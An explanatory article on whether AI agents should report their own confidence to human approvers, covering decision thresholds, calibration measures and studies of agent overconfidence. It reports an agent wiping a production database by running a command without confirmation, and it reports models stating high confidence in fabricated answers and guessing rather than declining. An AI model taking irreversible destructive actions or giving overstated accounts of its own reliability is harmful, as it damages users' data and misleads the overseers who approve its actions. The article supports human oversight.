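# Should an AI system report its own confidence to the person approving its actions?

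## What an approver needs from a confidence figure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Many organizations let agents take routine actions alone but make them ask a person, the approver, to allow or refuse the risky ones. A developer can also have the agent attach a self-report, which is an estimate of its confidence in its own action or work, such as "90% confident". Whether the request should include a self-report depends first on what the figure is a probability of and whether it could change the approver's decision. It also depends on how accurate the figure is and how people react to it.

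### What the figure refers to

Suppose a coding agent reworking some pages of a website asks to run a command against the production database, the live database behind the site. The command compares the database's structure with the project's migration files, the scripts that record how that structure has changed. The request ends with "Confidence: 90%".

In July 2026 a real agent did much the same without asking. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran such a comparison for a personal web project. The agent specified the production database as the "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the migration tool empties before it replays the migrations. The tool wiped all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the data. The developer had let the agent run commands without manual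 confirmation.

The 90% in the request could be the probability that this step is correct, meaning that the command runs and returns a true comparison. It could also be the probability that the whole task succeeds and the new pages work, that the user wanted this action at all, or that the action will cause no harm.

Researchers who measure agents' confidence mostly mean one of the first two. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for the probability that an agent completes an entire coding task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, also chose eventual success, arguing that a long task has many valid paths, so "correct" is poorly defined for a single step. Researchers consider the user's wishes less often. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes existing methods for leaving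 out uncertainty from other parties, such as users. A broader definition of success can take the user's wishes into account. The prompts in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), written for judging customer-service agents, count any action that the task did not ask for as a failure.

Potential harm and the user's wishes bear directly on approval. The correctness of the step also matters, but a command can return the correct result and still empty the database. The chance of completing the whole task can mislead the approver. An agent may have a 40% chance of finishing because the remaining work is hard, even though the step awaiting approval only reads a file. Or it may have a 95% chance because several routes lead to the goal, yet request a dangerous step that is unnecessary for any of them. The approver needs a comparison between allowing this action and not allowing it. In *Uncertainty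 Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) list such a measure, the gain from intervening now over letting the agent continue, but note that the field has no standard way to estimate it.

An approver also can't work out the chance that a whole task will succeed from figures for single steps. Lin and colleagues give an example in which one fair coin decides two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so "50%" is accurate for each, and multiplying gives 25% for the pair. But the pair succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. For ten steps at an accurate 90% each, when the agent can't repair a failed step, multiplying gives 35%, but the true chance can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how the failures overlap.

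### The break-even probability

Let "success" now mean that the action turns out as the approver would want, harm included. How high must its probability be? Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, give the approver three payoffs: u_s is the value of approving an action that then succeeds, u_f the value of approving one that fails, and u_d the value of withholding approval. If the chance of success is p, approving is worth p·u_s + (1 − p)·u_f on average, and withholding is worth u_d. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

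p_min = (u_d − u_f) / (u_s − u_f)

The approver does better to approve when the real chance of success, p, is above p_min, and to refuse when it is below. If a successful database command is worth +1, a failed one −9, and refusal 0, then p_min = (0 + 9) / (1 + 9) = 0.9, so the agent's 90%, if accurate, makes approving and refusing equally good. The average gain from approving is 10 × (p − 0.9). Small errors near the threshold therefore lose little. Approving an action whose real chance is 85% loses half a point on average, and approving one whose real chance is 50% loses four.

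The threshold depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. With a complete backup and a quick restore, the loss from failure might be 1 instead of 9, which lowers p_min to 0.5. If the backup recovers only some of the data, as in Antipov's case, the loss might be 4 and the threshold 0.8. With no backup and a business that depends on the data, the loss might be 99 and the threshold 0.99. Refusing can also cause a loss. If the site is down and that loss is 2, the original threshold of 0.9 falls to 0.7. The confidence figure includes none of this, so the same 90% can justify approval in one case and refusal in another.

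*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that offered to schedule meetings from email. The threshold applied to the probability that the user wanted the service, and it was lower when an unwanted action would do less harm. Horvitz also added a third option, asking the user, which replaced the single threshold with two. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

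An approver usually has a third option, such as a dry run. Suppose a check lowers the payoff by 0.2 and always reveals whether the command would succeed. With the original payoffs, checking is worth p − 0.2, which is better than refusing when p is above 0.2 and better than approving blindly when p is below about 0.98. An approver should therefore run the check whether the reported confidence is 60% or 90%.

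Approval requests also tend to be for actions with high break-even probabilities. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes design guidance for companies that build agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval and reserves explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Where a company follows that guidance, the requests that reach a person have high break-even probabilities, so a useful confidence figure would have to distinguish 90% from 99%. The guidance also asks for an impact assessment in each request, which helps the approver judge u_f.

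### Calibration and discrimination

Comparing a figure with 0.9 makes sense only if the figure behaves like a probability. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often actions succeed, so that actions given 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its overall level. The table shows an invented record of ten database actions, eight of them successful, with the confidence that three agents might have stated.

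| Action | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an empty column | success | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Create an index | success | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Create a table | success | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Edit one settings row | success | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Grant read access | success | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Rename a column | success | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Merge duplicate users | success | 80% | 60% | 95% |
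| Delete old sessions | success | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Change a column's type | failure | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Rebuild from migrations | failure | 80% | 60% | 95% |

Agent A always states its average success rate. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the approver choose between actions. An approver who requires 90% confidence refuses all ten, and one who requires 50% approves all ten. Both could have made the same decisions from the agent's general record alone. Agent B is also calibrated, since all five of its 100% actions and three of its five 60% actions succeed, but its figures help the approver distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. Agent C ranks the actions in the same order as B but overstates its chances of success on the harder half.

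| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Total payoff at a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | +5 | −10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success rate across groups of actions with similar stated confidence. Agent C is off by 1 point on its 99% group and by 35 points on its 95% group, which averages to 0.18. ECE depends on how the analyst groups the actions. An agent that said 70% for the first five actions and 90% for the last five would have an ECE of 0.30 if the two sets were grouped separately, but zero if they were combined, because the errors would cancel. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method ranks higher.

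AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn success received higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The record contains 16 such pairs, and B scores 13 out of 16. AUROC also depends on when the agent gives its figure, and an approver often has to decide well before the final step. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites a result from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where confidence at the final step had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average over all steps.

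The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. The score combines discrimination and calibration. In the table, every agent has a baseline of 0.16, the score for always stating the average. Discrimination lowers the scores of B and C by 0.04 each, and poor calibration raises C's by 0.06.

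Recalibration, a correction fitted on past outcomes that maps stated confidence to observed success rates, can repair C. It would turn 99% into 100% and 95% into 60%, and C would become B. It cannot help A. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) points out that a correction that keeps the order of the figures leaves AUROC unchanged.

Real agents can be much closer to A than to B. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex judge finished patches from the same model, a standard recalibration method cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected figures were accurate on average but barely separated good patches from bad ones. Hathidara trained small agents to predict their own success, which lowered the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. However, only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so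 always reporting 5.7% would have scored 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges this and bases the case for the method on AUROC and related measures instead.

Lovén and Tarkoma use "calibrated" differently, to describe a report that equals the reporter's own probability. An agent with bad estimates could meet that standard and still be wrong nine times in ten.

### Judging a recommendation and guarding a gate

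AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* describes two kinds of review. In the "evaluator pattern", the reviewer decides whether the agent's recommendation is correct, and AWS regards the agent's confidence in its own output as the useful signal. In the "gate pattern", the reviewer decides whether to allow a high-risk action. Here AWS prefers signals from systems independent of the agent, such as policy checks and anomaly detection, reasoning that an agent that thought the action wrong would not have proposed it.

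According to this argument from selection, the agent has already screened out its doubtful ideas, so its confidence in the rest adds little. But the same reasoning applies to the evaluator, because an agent would not make a recommendation it thought wrong either. Screening also makes the figure redundant only if the agent screens at least as strictly as the approver. If an agent proposes whatever it considers more likely right than wrong, its confidence in its proposals can range from 50% to 100%. An approver who needs 90% would want to know where in that range the database command falls.

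There is also evidence that models do not screen this way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten models could answer or decline hard exam questions, scoring +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 9 would give the same 0.9 threshold as the database example. The models hardly changed how often they declined across penalties from 0.1 to 100. At penalties of 10 and above, their choices matched what their stated confidence implied in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Every model's score improved when the researchers applied the threshold to its stated confidence to decide whether it should answer. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the models' decisions did not reflect, which counts against AWS's premise. This is limited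 support for self-report, though, because every model still scored below the zero it would have earned by declining every question, and because the experiment tested exam answers rather than database commands.

Kumaran's experiments lend some support to AWS's conclusion. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or withdraw it. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. It was usually a better predictor of whether the model would commit than of whether the answer was correct. If that carries over to agents, the figure in an approval request largely repeats what the approver already knows, that the agent is ready to go ahead. The two studies are compatible because confidence can track how ready a model is to commit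 even if the threshold at which it holds back doesn't change with the stakes.

The better reason to separate the two reviews is that they address different questions. An evaluator asks whether the work is right, which is roughly what a self-report estimates. A gatekeeper asks whether the action is permitted, whether anyone wanted it and what it could destroy, and an agent can be highly confident of success while missing all of that. The confidence figure also reflects any errors the agent hasn't noticed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* makes a related point about rating risk. It warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request may rate a dangerous action as safe, so fixed rules should determine the final decision. Honest mistakes can distort a confidence figure in the same way. The agent in Antipov's report had mistaken the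 production database for a disposable one, and any confidence it stated would have rested on that error. A simple rule comparing the addresses of the shadow and production databases would not have depended on the agent's belief about which database it was using.

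## How confidence is read from a language model, and how well it tracks correct answers

The request in the database example ended with "Confidence: 90%", a figure the agent wrote itself. A developer can also compute a figure from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it gives to "True". Researchers have compared these methods mostly on single questions with known answers, which are easier to score than an agent's actions.

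### Asking for a number or a phrase

Verbalized confidence is confidence expressed in the text of a model's output. The simplest way to get it is to request it along with the answer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) requested "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Other researchers make a second call that includes the model's finished answer and requests a rating. The scale may run from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also used a set of phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". These methods need only the model's text, so they work with any model.

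Models often use only a small part of the confidence scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding about instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following instructions. When researchers simply asked for a percentage, models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer was right. Such a model behaves much like Agent A in the table of database actions, except that its figure is too high.

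A model's stated confidence also changes with text that has no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, added a line of criticism, praise or nonsense before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the model's token probabilities. Telling the model to make its stated confidence reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference.

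Another problem with self-reports is that the agent is rating its own work. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models answers and had them write only the probability that each was correct. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given. The researchers didn't tell the models who had written each answer, so this tendency doesn't depend on the answers being labeled as the model's own.

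### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Token-probability confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For an answer y with T tokens after a prompt x, the probability of the whole sequence is

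p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Further tokens can only lower the product, which makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.71. Multiple-choice questions are simpler, because the developer can take the scores of the option letters alone and rescale them to add up to 1.

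According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), token probabilities are the only confidence signal that a language model produces automatically. The developer doesn't need an extra call to the model to get them, but does need access to them. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights has that access. Customers of a commercial model depend on the provider, and Mason and Anand (2026) note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that early commercial interfaces returned token probabilities, while recent reasoning models often don't.

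The probability of a single wording understates a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose someone asks which database a site uses, and the model assigns 40% to "PostgreSQL", 35% to "Postgres" and 15% to "It's Postgres". These all mean the same thing, so the model assigns 90% to one meaning, but its most likely wording gets only 40%. Semantic entropy accounts for this by measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Computing it involves sampling several answers, using another model to group those that mean the same, and adding up the probabilities within each group. Zhang and colleagues drew five samples per question, which takes several times as much computation as drawing one. The same problem arises with an agent's commands, since there are usually several ways to write a command that does the same thing.

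Token probabilities also depend on all the text before the answer. When a model reasons at length first, that text usually contains the conclusion already, which can push the probability of the final answer toward 1 whether or not the conclusion is right.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a method called P(True). It gets around the problem of wording because the model's verdict on its answer is a single token, however long or oddly phrased the answer was. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes one version. The developer shows the model the question and its own full response, and asks whether the answer is true or false, with the letter A standing for "True". The developer then requests the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens, finds the one for A and converts it to a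 probability. For example, a log-probability of −0.22 becomes 0.80.

This method requires a second call to the model and access to its probabilities. The model is also judging its own answer, so it can make the same mistakes in the judgment as in the answer.

Tian and colleagues argued in 2023 for asking a model to state its confidence. In models fine-tuned with human feedback, they found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from the model's samples. This finding was useful to developers whose provider returned only text. Kim and Kang describe later comparisons with different results. One from 2024 found token probabilities better than stated confidence on less common questions, and another found agreement among repeated answers better than stated confidence.

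Kim and Kang's main experiment suggests why. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each model gave an answer and stated its confidence as a probability in the same reply. The researchers then kept the answer fixed and computed its token probability after different preceding texts. When the preceding text was only the question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, not far above guessing. When it was the prompt that had actually produced the answer, the AUROC was 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both comparisons, so whether it did better than token probability depended on the preceding text.

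Most of the change came from adding an instruction to reply with only a short guess. Without it, a model may open with a full sentence, which likely explains why the short answer gets a low probability whatever the model's confidence in it. It is probably fairer to measure confidence where the model produced the answer, and there token probability ranks answers somewhat better than stated confidence does. Neither was close to calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probability.

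### Stated confidence and internal signals

Zhang and colleagues found only a weak relation between the confidence a language model states and its token probabilities. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options, and ranged from judging grammar to picking the humorous misspelling of a film title. On these, the average correlation between stated and token-probability confidence was 0.135, which means that one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. On the two tasks with free-form answers, the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic entropy instead, and the strength of the relation varied with the task and the model.

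The relation was stronger when Zhang and colleagues averaged both figures over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt, with a correlation of 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models score higher on both measures than base models, which lack the extra training. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation of the averages was about zero. Their figures tend to bunch near the top of both scales, which leaves little room for correlation. An approver decides about one action at a time, so the weak relation on individual questions is the relevant one.

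A weak correlation doesn't show which of the two figures is wrong, and stated confidence can still be useful. In a small test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by vote. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence, from 0 to 10, gave an accuracy of 78.3%, against 73.1% for a plain majority vote. The answers in the plain vote came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, which may account for part of the gain.

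There is stronger evidence that some internal form of confidence affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and large open models from DeepSeek and Qwen) 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. They recorded token-probability confidence and, in a separate call, stated confidence, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% originally. The confidence recorded beforehand was a far better predictor of which questions it would skip than question difficulty was.

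To test whether Gemma's internal confidence signal affects whether it answers, the researchers changed the signal directly. They compared the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest push toward low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% with the push toward low confidence and 53.7% with the push toward high confidence, so the added confidence did not make its answers more accurate.

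The researchers sorted the cases by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the direction they found may reflect both confidence and a separate inclination to abstain. They also tested the intervention in only one model.

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the four models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level, and all four abstained more often as that level rose. Gemma largely ignored the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the most effective one. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, while the exam experiment by Wang and colleagues left models to work one out from the penalty for wrong answers. This difference may explain why the models in the exam experiment hardly reacted to larger penalties.

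Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. (The paper's main text gives GPT-4o a token-probability AUROC of 0.90, which doesn't match the 0.746 in its supplementary table.) Stated confidence still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for token probability, which fits the finding from Kumaran's other experiments that stated confidence tracks readiness to commit.

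The correlation between stated confidence and raw token probability was 0.15 to 0.23, close to the result from the 30 smaller models. It rose to between 0.32 and 0.43 after temperature scaling, which recalibrates the probabilities by dividing the logits by a constant, spreading out values clustered near 1. Some of the weak agreement in Zhang and colleagues' study may therefore come from this clustering.

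### Confidence in fabrications

Mason and Anand report a worse result, that models state the highest confidence when they are making things up. They asked models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, meaning that a correct answer got higher confidence than a fabricated one in only about a third of pairs.

The paper gives few details of how the researchers elicited these figures or which questions produced them. Its main set has 200 questions, half of which have no valid answer because they concern invented people, fictional events, nonexistent citations or things nobody could know. The models tested on it had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Instead of stated confidence, Mason and Anand recommend token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token. It separated answerable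 from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757. But on citations it failed in the same direction as stated confidence, because the models produced fake references more fluently than real ones. The paper also contradicts itself on the general pattern, with one caption giving fabrications higher entropy than facts and another giving them lower entropy. The reversal of stated confidence needs a better-documented replication before anyone relies on its size.

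Three of these studies measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with very different results:

| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | Five open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Trivia, science, misconceptions, academic subjects | 0.70 on average |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models, 27 to 671 billion parameters | Hard factual questions, correct answer always among four options | 0.53 to 0.60 |
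| Mason and Anand | Four open model families | Factual questions and prompts that invite fabrication | 0.28 to 0.36 |

Larger models did not do better here, so the questions probably explain more of the spread than model size does. A broad mix contains many easy questions, to which a model can give higher confidence than to hard ones, while a uniformly hard set offers less of that contrast. A question about an invented syndrome can mislead a model because a fluent answer comes easily and nothing in the question shows that the syndrome is made up. An approver couldn't correct for this by treating high confidence as a sign of error, because on ordinary questions higher confidence tends to accompany correct answers.

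The causal result is compatible with the other two. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a confidence signal influences whether a model answers, which doesn't require the signal to be accurate or the model to report it faithfully. All their questions had a correct option, so the study didn't test how the signal behaves when a question's premise is false. A model can decline to answer when its internal confidence is low, report a number that only loosely tracks that confidence, and still have high confidence in something made up.

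Mason and Anand argue that no amount of training could fully solve the problem for someone who sees only the model's text. One of their proofs concerns a question about a study that may or may not exist. A model that has only the question to go on must respond in the same way in both cases, so it can't reliably answer when the study exists and abstain when it doesn't. The proof is correct, but it covers only answering and abstaining. The same model could reply that there is a 40% chance the study exists. That figure would be calibrated if 40% of such studies turned out to exist, though it wouldn't show whether this particular one does.

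### How often frontier models guess

All of these experiments used models well behind the current frontier. For newer ones, the firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related figure from its own benchmark of factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lets models decline to answer and defines a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

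The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a rate of 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92%. The firm removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, so the September and November figures aren't directly comparable.

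None of these numbers measures calibration, because the formula contains no stated probability. A model that answered 100 questions, stated 80% confidence in each answer and got 80 right would be perfectly calibrated. Its guessing rate would still be 100%, because all 20 of its failures would be wrong answers rather than declined questions. If another model declined 90 questions and answered ten with 99% confidence, getting six right, its guessing rate would be 4 out of 94, or about 4%, even though it overstated its chances of being right by 39 percentage points.

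The rate also leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark at maximum effort, answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its guessing rate is 57%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%. The scoring also rewards some guessing. A right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. On questions where it was 60% sure, it would be wrong 40% of the time.

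The rate is still relevant to AWS's argument that an agent wouldn't propose an action it thought wrong. When GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the right answer to a factual question, it gives a wrong one more often than not. If it treats actions the same way, its proposing an action is only weak evidence that the action is right.

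## How well agents predict whether their own work will succeed

On single questions, recent models' stated confidence can come close to their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.07 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 76% of the questions correctly. Claude's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.10, and it would have scored 0.18 by stating 76% every time, so its stated confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agents are usually much worse at estimating whether they will complete a whole task.

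### Why a long task is harder to judge

Small errors in an agent's confidence about each step can produce a large error in its confidence about a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and the agent can't repair a failed step. If the agent believes the chance is 99% per step, it expects to finish the task 82% of the time but finishes only 36% of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which raises the true figure and makes it harder to calculate. They also build on mistakes they haven't noticed. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, describes how misreading an ambiguous request early on can lead to "a confidently wrong outcome".

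Tools can make a model more or less confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small model with 3 billion parameters. On two sets of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% and 86% without tools, and 95% and 97% after it was trained to use web search. On three sets of math problems, running code lowered the average from about 97% to between 87% and 89%. A likely reason is that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, while faulty code often stops with an error.

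A long task also has many acceptable solutions. Two correct patches (sets of code changes) may have no lines in common, so a developer can't simply run the agent several times and count how often the results match.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered computer tasks to make them impossible, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it also abandoned the task, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. An approver would have learned more from a sentence describing the obstacle than from a confidence percentage.

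Matsnev separates two kinds of doubt that a single confidence figure combines. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure which of many similar shirts to pick, or unsure what the user wants because the request gives no color or size. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about the request separately, and made them ask the user whenever uncertainty about the request was high. Half of the test tasks left out necessary details. The agents were scored on F1, which rewards asking when a request is unclear and not asking otherwise. On simulated household chores, reporting the two figures raised F1 by 73% on average over five models, compared with reporting one. Matsnev still lists overconfidence as a main limitation of asking agents for such figures.

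### Estimates before and after 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models can predict their own success. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100, and a patch counted as a success if it passed automated tests.

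The estimates came from a second instance of the same model, which could read files and search the project's history but not run code. Before the work began, this instance saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, a reviewing instance saw the finished patch. In another version of the review, the reviewing instance was told to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
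|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average confidence estimate is far above the success rate, so the agents are clearly overconfident. The AUROCs are close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing, but they are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks per model. The 95% interval for ordinary review runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The agents' estimates could therefore be either useless or moderately useful for telling successes from failures.

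Estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews in all three models, despite using less information, but the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. For a task to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the agent might not know the setting's exact internal name. After the work, the reviewer called the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

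Recalibration cut GPT's expected calibration error to 0.01 but couldn't improve the ranking of its patches. GPT had given good and bad patches nearly the same estimates, so the best correction moved almost all of them close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%.

A model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is partly justified because GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. All four averages were still well above the actual success rates.

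### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Confidence fell in all three models. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its 27% success rate. But confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in the successes, by 46 percentage points compared with 38 in the failures.

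An approver who asked for Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through would therefore have seen 17% on average, compared with 61% for the finished patch. This general pessimism also lowered the ECE. GPT's ECE was 0.19 at the last checkpoint, better than the 0.30 it reached by looking for bugs, even though its AUROC at that checkpoint was only 0.53.

Confidence can also rise during the work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 software problems. The Claude Sonnet models all became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better at the end than after the first step. These estimates came from the agent doing the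 work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate instance whose instructions mentioned signs of confusion, which may be why its confidence fell.

Seeing their own failures made some models more careful. In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models could accept or decline a series of coding contracts, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and earned more as a result, though they became only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time.

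### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

The bug-finding reviewer sometimes found the actual fault. One patch for a library catalog added a book identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches, but it failed because a later function still left the identifier out of the results. The ordinary reviewer considered this small change consistent with the rest of the code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed the problem in the later function and gave it 25%.

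The researchers checked whether such cases were typical by comparing how far the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 or 12 points for both, so the review made it less confident without helping it distinguish good patches from bad ones. Recalibration would have corrected GPT's overconfidence better and with almost no effort. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. An approver would want this larger drop for bad patches, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

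Combining estimates from before and after the work involved a trade-off. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but an ECE of 0.44. Claude's results followed the same pattern.

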